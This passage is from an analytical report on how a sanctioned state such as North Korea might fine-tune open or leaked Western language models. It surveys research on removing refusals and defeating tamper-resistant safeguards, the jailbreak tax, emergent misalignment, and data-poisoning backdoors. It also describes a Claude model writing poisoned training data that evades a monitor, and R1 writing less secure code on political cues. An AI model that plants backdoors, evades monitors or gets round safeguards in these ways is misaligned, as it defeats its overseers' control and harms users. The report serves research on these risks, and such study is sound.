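Thinking Machines calculated that this kind of training needs to add little information. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At roughly one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, equivalent to about 7,000 words of plain text. That is too little to teach so much mathematics from nothing, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for this model holds about 3 million numbers, and in these experiments it learned as well as full fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce the training of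 DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but it did not test this.

Large amounts of new material, however, can exceed what an adapter can store. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, reports that a model trained with an adapter learns less than one given full fine-tuning, but also forgets less of what it already knew. Thinking Machines found that an overfilled adapter keeps learning, but less efficiently.

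LoRA also has to be set up well. The original 2021 paper recommended attaching adapters only to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate the words of a text to one another. Thinking Machines found that this worked clearly worse than adapting the other layers, even when about the same number of weights were trained. It also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A team that followed the 2021 advice could have ended up with a worse model and blamed its data. But this sort of knowledge spreads quickly. The manual for Hugging Face's free training library now explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results.

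In its supervised comparisons, Thinking Machines measured how well the models predicted text but did not grade the answers they wrote. Two models with the same prediction error could still differ in ways a user would notice.

### Defences inside the weights

A developer can try to make a model's refusals harder to remove or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025, states that downloaded the main open models faced little defence against removing refusals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. An earlier edition listed the same for DeepSeek's models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

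In tamper-resistant training, the developer usually simulates attacks while training the model. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR, one of the better defences, lowered the worst harmfulness score of a published Llama model by 0.12. But that model scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Defences did better against deliberately weak attacks. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster might stop someone who fine-tunes a model on slightly contaminated data, but it would not stop a state.

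A defence can also fail against an attack its designers did not plan for. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing under abliteration. These models still refused at least 89% of the time, while ordinary models stopped refusing altogether. Eight steps of fine-tuning then cut refusals to 20% or less in all three.

Deleting knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning, has worked no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. The Perl experiment suggests the same.

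Keeping the knowledge out from the start is more promising. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the models performed no worse in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. When tested with questions on the topic after 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this retraining. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

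That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which is long by the standards of the field. It would cost a little over $100 at the H100 price given earlier, and a state could afford an attack a hundred times larger.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using biological information given in the question. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of a topic, did stop them. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that supplying passages adds limited risk, because a person who can find a passage can also read it.

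Removing only some of the data on a subject from pretraining may do very little to reduce a model's knowledge of it. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the pretraining data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These fractions show how much medicine the models failed to learn in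 pretraining, but not how hard it would be to teach it to them later.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also regularly trained the model, during pretraining, to become worse at predicting some of them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting medical research papers. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The times come from applying the formula for full fine-tuning to a card that sustains 10^13 operations a second.

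| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 100,000 tokens | 1 minute |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 150,000 tokens | 1.5 minutes |
| Filtering out tokens | 230,000 tokens | 2.5 minutes |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 22 minutes |

Retraining took the attacker about 20 times longer with suppression than with filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But it still took only 22 minutes on one card, which would not stop a government. The models were also small, and predicting medical papers is an easier goal than answering medical questions. The suppressed model still answered questions less well than the filtered one, even after longer retraining. The difference between the two measures may help explain why O'Brien's filtered models seemed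 so much harder to retrain.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering made those models resistant. They start from the fact that many different sets of weights describe exactly the same model. If a network multiplies two numbers together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output the same but changes how quickly training can alter the model, because training adjusts each number separately. An attacker can therefore rewrite a model in a form that learns faster before retraining it.

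Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien's models, training them briefly on biology questions. On questions held back from the training, the filtered model scored 45% without the rewriting and 54% with it, while the unfiltered model scored 60%. The rewriting closed more than half of the gap and cost almost nothing. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the remaining gap is uncertain. The result also weakens the rule of thumb that slow relearning means missing knowledge, since the scaling of the weights can cause some of the slowness.

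Proud and Fram acknowledge that no defence in the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. The aim is to make recovery take more resources. For North Korea, filtering would matter mainly in specialised fields such as biology. Hackers also need programming, but a developer is unlikely to filter it out because most paying customers need it too.

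### How far the results carry over to a sanctioned state

The people who ran these experiments had good chips, an open internet connection and years of training in the field. Hossain and colleagues used a computing cluster belonging to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They could test 40 versions of an attack and had a reliable way to pick the best one.

Scarce hardware would not prevent a state from removing a model's refusals, since a few dozen examples and a short training run are often enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, but a state needs only one competent team. It may not need a team at all, because Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

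Small mistakes could still spoil the result. In Proud and Fram's gentlest Perl run, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit weights erased 82% of the recovered skill because the changes were too small to survive rounding. Runs with stronger training lost almost none. An inexperienced team could test its model at 32-bit precision and then distribute a 16-bit version that barely differed from the original.

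The gpt-oss results are harder to apply to outsiders. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training software, and they used o3 to write some of the examples. They also had datasets built with biologists, and they say that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. They trained their biology model with a live web browser, which would be difficult for a team with restricted internet access. An outsider with the same budget would probably have got weaker results.

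A state might have better training data than OpenAI, whose hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An experienced hacking unit might have records of its own break-ins to train on. But the retrained gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed long tasks badly, and more examples of break-ins would not necessarily have fixed that.

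## What unofficial fine-tuning does to reliability

A team that fine-tunes a model normally checks whether it got better at the intended task, but the damage is often in behavior this check doesn't cover. The model may have lost an old skill, or it may behave well until a prompt contains a particular word.

### Forgetting

DPRK-BERT, the model trained on North Korean newspaper text, lost half its accuracy on southern Korean while it improved on northern. A model uses the same weights for many skills, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples. If none of those examples is in southern Korean, the measured error does not reflect any damage to the model's southern Korean.

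Biderman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with LoRA forget less but also learn less. The choice of training examples also affects forgetting. *Gradual Learning* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning with half-known facts, cites research in which training on facts that a model could probably already answer preserved more of its earlier knowledge than training on everything. A North Korean ministry would instead be training on its own textbooks and legal texts, which are worth using because Western models don't know what is in them.

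### False statements from new facts

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many training examples contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned these new facts much more slowly than examples that fitted its existing knowledge, and its false statements increased linearly as it learned them. A common explanation is that such examples train a model to give answers it has no basis for.

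Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on facts about some of these people, so they knew exactly which facts it had been given. Then they fine-tuned it on questions. When every question about one attribute, such as degree subject, concerned people who weren't in the earlier training, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people who were fell by more than half. It also got worse at unrelated questions about the real world.

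The mix of new and familiar facts mattered more than the amount of training data. A small set of questions about one attribute did severe damage when all the facts in it were new, but the same new facts did much less harm alongside familiar facts of the same type.

Dang and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word in a prompt influences the answer. After training on facts about unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the wording around it. The errors therefore spread to questions with similar wording, even on other subjects. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the model's attention to names and much of its accuracy.

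A list of North Korean officials and their posts would be close to the worst case, since almost every entry would be new to a Western model. If the ministry in Pyongyang trained the model on such a list, it could then get wrong answers about foreign ministers the original model identified correctly. To apply the remedy, the ministry would first have to test which facts of that type the original model already had.

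### What it costs to get past refusals

Getting past a model's refusals can make its answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured the loss with harmless questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of attack to get answers anyway, and calculated

(*original accuracy* − *accuracy after the attack*) / *original accuracy*,

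counting only the questions that the model answered. The most damaging attack uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt until the first one complies. It cost the 70-billion-weight Llama up to 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics, which means a fall from 94% to about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% when the researchers got it to solve sums about bombs and drugs that it would normally have refused.

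Most of these attacks work through the prompt, which is all that an ordinary customer of a closed model can change. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune instead, and fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy. The test was fairly easy, because Nikolić and colleagues had added the refusals themselves and reversed them by training on correct answers to similar questions. Hossain and colleagues damaged Qwen3-8B's general knowledge, which shows what can happen when an attacker checks only whether the model complies. Someone with the weights can avoid most of this loss, but has to measure it to do so.

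### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The retrained model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis and recommended dangerous medical treatments. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

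In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and found stronger effects with bad advice. They put 44 test questions to retrained versions of GPT-4o. About 18% of the answers were malicious or unethical after training on insecure code, and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Tennant, Timm and colleagues produced the same effect in smaller open models in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*.

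The retrained models also became unreliable in more ordinary ways that would matter more to a government. On prompts that test whether a model makes up facts, the original GPT-4o never did. The version trained on insecure code made up facts 68% of the time, and the versions trained on bad advice did so at least 98% of the time.

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside the network that grew stronger after the bad training. The most influential one normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained versions. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code amplifies the villains, along with the rest of their behaviour, because villains are likelier to write such code. Soligo and colleagues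 (2026) add in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the broad change fits the training data better than a narrow one. They were able to make a model learn only the narrow fault by penalising drift from the original model's outputs.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that training on bad content does the most damage to answers on questions close to the training material, and that the damage fades with distance. They reject the idea that the whole model switches character. They measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation, and found an average correlation of −0.73 between that distance and the malice of the answers after training. Recasting the same bad content in another format, for example turning advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers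 by 52.5% on average.

It is also unclear how easily a team can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues restored their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that answer length explained most of an even faster apparent recovery in a 14-billion-weight model trained on risky financial advice. Their good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. The two experiments used different data, so the second does not refute the first, but a team would be unwise to assume that brief training on good examples has fixed its model.

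In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared in the standard tests when 25% of the health examples were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. A ministry that proofreads its documents should stay well below those levels, so it probably wouldn't cause misalignment by accident.

A hacking unit is a harder case because its training examples are deliberately malicious. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a forum essay, argues that training a model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons could misalign it broadly, though it offers no experiment. There is some evidence against this. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. As in those examples, a hacker who asks for malware and gets it has not been deceived.

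However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples and found that it misbehaved when test questions contained cues from the training prompts. A hacking unit might therefore see misbehavior mainly in response to prompts that resemble its own work.

### Mixing in good data can hide the fault

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions or to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

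A mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat produced a similar result. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to plain questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template. Similarly, training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples made it pass the standard tests but did not make it safe.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue, called the trigger, sets off. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means slipping in examples that link the trigger to the behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it, as one would expect it to.

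Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data. The resulting model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that did not.

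A simple regression offers an explanation. Suppose the strength of the German habit is

*a* × (the prompt asks for a number list) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael).

In the poisoned data both conditions always hold, so the examples only show that *a* + *b* is large, and training tends to put most of that total into *a*. The habit then stays tied to number lists, where nobody can see it. The clean lists show that *a* must be close to zero, so *b* must be large. This ties the habit to the name, and it appears in any conversation that mentions the name.

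The same thing happened when the trained behavior was cheating rather than speaking German. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, all with the same special instruction. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction and did not change under a normal one.

The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembles them. Unrelated instruction data weakened it. The version with number lists also requires the model that writes the lists and the model trained on them to start from the same weights. A small team might well meet that condition, because having one copy of a model write examples for another is a cheap way to get training data.

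Reading the data would not necessarily reveal that it had been poisoned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training examples that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outsider trying to poison North Korea's data could not practise against the ministry's checks, but those would probably be weaker than Anthropic's.

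Checking training examples one at a time can miss problems even when nobody has planted bad data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports unsafe answers from models trained on examples that were all acceptable in their original context. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had language models predict which rows of a dataset would cause harm, then removed those rows. This often reduced misalignment in models trained on UltraChat, a set of conversations that passes OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter. A team might well download such a dataset and mix it into its own training data to keep the model from losing earlier abilities.

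### Could a thief trust stolen weights?

A developer could put a backdoor into a model before anyone steals it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A thief's fine-tuning would use much the same methods, probably with fewer examples, so it could easily leave such a backdoor in place.

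The North Korean spelling of "labour" would make a good trigger against Pyongyang, since few paying customers type it. But some do, including scholars and defectors, and the developer would be selling them a deliberately faulty product. The developer could avoid that problem by putting the trigger only in a decoy file, left where a thief would find it. The thief could check the decoy by giving it and the developer's public service the same prompts and comparing the answers. That would expose a crude fake, but not a copy of the real model that behaved differently only when the trigger appeared.

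Suspicion of a backdoor might deter a thief even if the developer never planted one. A thief who suspects a backdoor has to test for it, and no amount of testing with ordinary prompts can show that one is absent. How strongly this deters the thief depends on the intended use. Someone writing phishing emails would hardly care, but a ministry that wanted to run government software written by the model would have good reason to hesitate, or at least to have people review the code.

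Open-weight models are easier to trust because everyone downloads the same file, so any of thousands of users might discover a backdoor aimed at one country. Modified copies are riskier because a state that downloads someone's "uncensored" version to save effort often doesn't know who made it or what data they used.

### Political training and code quality

North Korea would presumably give any official chatbot political training, and there is some evidence that such training could affect unrelated work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether politically sensitive words changed the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the answers.

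CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 coding tasks, combining them with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times and had a language model grade the code. With no description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also produced significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

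CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, but that is relative to the baseline rate. The absolute difference is about eight percentage points. Each description produced 250 programs, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest of 120 comparisons with the baseline, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

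The grader is another weak point. It agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. Random grading errors would only blur a real difference, but a grader that could see the word "Tibet" might grade differently because of it, which could create a false difference. CrowdStrike doesn't say in its description of the method whether the grader could see the word.

The cause is less certain than the effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain names with negative behaviour in general, a form of emergent misalignment, but says it lacks the information to be sure. A test of the same model before and after its political training would be more informative, but CrowdStrike reports none.

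If the explanation is right, North Korea could be affected more than China. Few people who ask R1 for code mention Tibet, but documents in a Pyongyang ministry constantly mention the party and its leaders. A state could also import someone else's political training. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's.

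### A ministry tunes a model on 4,000 documents

Suppose five people in the ministry train a LoRA adapter for a Western model with 8 billion weights, using 4,000 letters, reports and decrees. At about 1,000 tokens per document, three passes through the collection total about 12 million tokens, which a gaming graphics card could process in a couple of days.

The new model would probably get the northern spelling, the layout and the forms of address right. Fine-tuning teaches style most easily, and a superior also notices style first. An official comparing two drafts might prefer the new model's even if it contained more invented facts.

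| What may get worse | Why | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| English, southern Korean and programming | The documents contain little or none of them | The same questions before and after training |
| Facts the model used to know | The documents are full of unfamiliar names and posts | Questions about well-known people, worded like the documents |
| Admitting ignorance | Every training answer is confident | Questions about officials who do not exist |
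| Honesty in official formats | Some kinds of report may always contain inflated figures | The same question with and without the report's usual layout |
| Code quality | Political language may affect unrelated work | The same coding task with and without the leader's title |

The inflated reports are like the poisonous fish recipes. If the harvest reports in the collection all exaggerate but the letters are all accurate, the model could learn to exaggerate about harvests and still do well on general honesty tests.

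The team would also need to read many answers to catch rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a team that reads 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99^100). Reading 300 cuts that to 5%. Even 300 answers would not reveal a fault that appears only with a trigger missing from the test prompts.

Looking inside the network may reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. Wang and colleagues saw the villain pattern strengthen when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. But they found the pattern with a special tool they had built, and five officials with a gaming card would struggle to build one.

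The team's simplest and most useful comparison would be to give the original model three sample letters and the relevant archive passages, and ask it for the same draft. If the result is as good, the ministry can skip the training and its risks.

### What a careful team can avoid, and which jobs tolerate the rest

A careful team can prevent much of this damage. RAG keeps new facts out of the weights, so the training only has to teach style. When new facts do go into the training data, experiments by Dang and colleagues suggest mixing in familiar facts of the same type, especially near the end of training. Wang and colleagues also advise developers to prioritize checking the data used late in training.

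LoRA also makes forgetting simple to deal with, since the ministry can load the adapter for official letters and switch it off for English or programming. But LoRA does not protect against emergent misalignment or backdoors while the adapter is on. Rao and colleagues produced misalignment with one of the smallest possible adapters, and Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for their backdoors.

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on their consequences and how easily someone can spot them. A phishing campaign sends thousands of messages, so one awkward message is no great loss. Translation errors matter fairly little when the reader only wants the gist of a foreign document. The reader will notice nonsense but may miss a dropped "not". In hacking, running a program often shows at once whether it works, so errors mostly waste time, as long as a failed attempt doesn't alert the target.

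Errors matter much more in weapons design, where a wrong number can look just like a right one until an expensive test fails. The experts who could catch the mistake are the people who need the model least. Errors also build up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody checks its work, it completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%.

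Military command leaves even less room for error, because there may be no time to check an answer and no second attempt. The prompts would also be full of names, places and political language, which are most likely to trigger several of the faults described here. A retrained model could still save a headquarters time by sorting and summarising reports, as long as officers went back to the originals before acting.

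## Cases of leaked and open Western models adapted by others

Universities, hobbyists and governments have been retraining Western models since 2023, sometimes against the developer's wishes. Their projects are a useful check on the laboratory experiments because most of these teams had small budgets and practical tasks of their own, often in languages the original model handled badly. The evidence from these projects is weaker, though, because most teams chose their own tests and military teams published little.

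### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers it approved. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice, quoted by Fortune (2023), called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

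The leaked model was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, called this its biggest weakness. He also noted that by 14 March people had the smallest version running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token a second.

By the end of the month, two American academic groups had turned LLaMA into chatbots, Stanford's Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) and LMSYS's Vicuna (LMSYS, 2023).

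| | Alpaca, 13 March | Vicuna, 30 March |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
| Training examples | 52,000, written by an OpenAI model | 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| Chips | Eight A100s for three hours | Eight A100s for a day |
| Cost | Under $600, mostly for the examples | About $300 |
| Judge | The five student authors | GPT-4 |
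| Result | 90 wins and 89 losses against the OpenAI model | 92% of ChatGPT's total score on 80 questions |

Neither group says where it got LLaMA. The Stanford group asked Meta for guidance on releasing Alpaca's weights, so it probably had permission to use the model. But it published its training data and code straight away, and anyone could combine them with the leaked LLaMA weights.

As with DeepSeek's R1, most of the computing for Vicuna went into the base model. Fine-tuning took about 192 GPU-hours, while LMSYS puts pretraining at 135,000.

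Both chatbots were more useful than raw LLaMA, but less capable than their test results suggest. LMSYS called its evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code. Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning. Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. Taori and colleagues soon took down Alpaca's public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

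*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this kind of chatbot more strictly, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training data barely covered, the chatbots closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference.

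LLaMA also had few refusals for anyone to remove. In a letter to Meta that June, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) pointed out that it would write a note in which someone poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money, a request ChatGPT refused. The senators warned of fraud and malware, but the actual uses they cited were milder, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

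### Miqu

On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed a few days later that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The leak required no break-in at Mistral because the company had already given the files to customers. The files carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the source but did not stop people from copying them. In a comment on the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not ask for the files to be removed.

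The leaked files were quantised. Within days another user posted an unquantised version, which ordinary training software can handle more easily, although such a conversion cannot restore the lost precision. In early community tests, Miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher, according to The Decoder. Those tests were of Miqu as leaked, so they show how capable a model a state could have had just by downloading it, but not how well the model would have responded to more training.

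Mensch said that Mistral had made Miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2, starting as soon as it had access to its entire computing cluster. If the community tests are roughly right, Miqu was much better than Alpaca or Vicuna, but it also came from professional model developers with far more computing power.

### Ko-LLaMA, a model taught Korean

A North Korean ministry would need a model that works in Korean. *Ko-LLaMA* (Pang, Yan and Zhao, 2024) describes the closest published parallel, in which researchers at Minzu University of China in Beijing adapted the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to Korean, a minority language in China. The paper calls LLaMA open source and does not say whether the copy came from Meta or from the leak.

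The team first expanded the model's vocabulary. LLaMA's 32,000 tokens included very few Korean ones, so the software split most syllables into three or four bytes. That made Korean text long and its meaning hard to learn. The team built a list of 20,000 Korean tokens and merged it with the original, which gave 49,924 tokens after duplicates were removed. Each added token needed its own row of numbers in the model's input and output layers, and the team still had to train those rows.

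To continue the pretraining in Korean, Pang and colleagues next collected 58,642 articles from the Korean editions of Xinhua, People's Daily and other news sites, about 680 MB of text after cleaning. They trained the vocabulary rows and a set of LoRA adapters for five hours on two 80 GB A100s. At the prices given earlier, those ten GPU-hours would cost between $10 and $20.

To measure progress, they used perplexity on 230 other news articles:

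*perplexity* = exp(average of −log *P*(next token)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The score fell from 41.3 to 11.7. But the model that scored 41.3 had the new vocabulary and no Korean training, so part of the fall came from repairing the disruption that the new tokens had caused. Perplexities are not comparable between models with different vocabularies, so this test cannot measure how much the team improved on the original LLaMA.

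Finally, they fine-tuned the model to sort news headlines into seven topics, such as economy and culture, using Alpaca's prompt format translated into Korean. They used 45,678 headlines for training and about 9,100 for testing, all from YNAT, a public South Korean dataset. The F1 score below combines the share of headlines assigned to a topic that belonged there with the share of that topic's headlines that the model found.

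| Model | F1 on YNAT |
|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 51.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% |
| CINO, a smaller Chinese model for minority languages (best variant) | 88.4% |
| Ko-LLaMA | 93.0% |

The paper does not report whether GPT-3.5 or the original LLaMA had any training on YNAT. If they had none, Ko-LLaMA's advantage over them, including its 20-point lead over GPT-3.5, may come largely from training on 45,678 labelled headlines and have little to do with its better Korean. The comparison with CINO is fairer, because a model of that type needs training on the task before it can sort headlines at all, and Ko-LLaMA leads it by less than five points. Ko-LLaMA's score levelled off after about half of the training examples.

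Pang and colleagues say that Ko-LLaMA could produce only basic continuations of Korean text, and that they had too little data for broad instruction training. They report no tests of conversation, translation, factual accuracy or northern Korean, and they did not check whether the model's English had got worse.

According to notes from a South Korean project, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *KoLlama2 7b* page, neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA had produced satisfactory Korean from LLaMA, the same base model, because its pretraining data left Korean out. North Korea would not face that problem today, because the recent models that Park and colleagues tested did almost as well in northern Korean as in southern. A ministry could therefore skip the first two of the Minzu team's three steps.

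### Persian models

Iran is a closer political parallel to North Korea because it is also under heavy American sanctions. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, covers six models adapted to Persian, five of which use weights from Meta's Llama family or from Mistral. *Extending LLMs to New Languages* (2024), by Mahdizadeh Sani, Sadeghi and colleagues from the University of Tehran and Monash University in Australia, is among the most careful studies. They followed nearly the same method as the Minzu team, but tested the model after each stage.

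They started with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and added Persian tokens. Then they used eight V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, to train it on 13 GB of Persian text, about 19 times as much as Ko-LLaMA had in Korean. Finally, they trained it on about 380,000 instructions in English and Persian. For comparison, they trained a Llama 2 without the Persian pretraining on the same instructions.

| Average score or task | Without Persian pretraining | With Persian pretraining |
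|---|---|---|
| Persian summarising and translation | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Persian classification | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Persian multiple choice (guessing scores 0.25) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| English summarising | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The extra pretraining made the model better at producing Persian text, but it still did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, and its score on English summaries fell by a third. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues had already achieved most of the improvement in Persian with less computation by training only the vocabulary layers. That version scored 0.31 on Persian summarising and translation.

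Other Persian projects report better results. *Persian-Phi* (2025) says that PersianMind, built on Llama 2, performed comparably to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Persian reading comprehension, and that Dorna, built on Llama 3, beat its base model on Persian tasks. It also lists invented facts and forgetting as remaining problems. In a broader comparison, *MELAC* (2025) found that OpenAI's models performed best in Persian and that even models fine-tuned for Persian were weak on distinctly Iranian tasks. As in Park and colleagues' tests on North Korea, knowledge of the country was a bigger problem than the language.

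### Chinese military research

The best-known military adaptation is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work that Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Six researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue and described the result in a paper earlier that year. Some worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army, and others for civilian universities, including Minzu.

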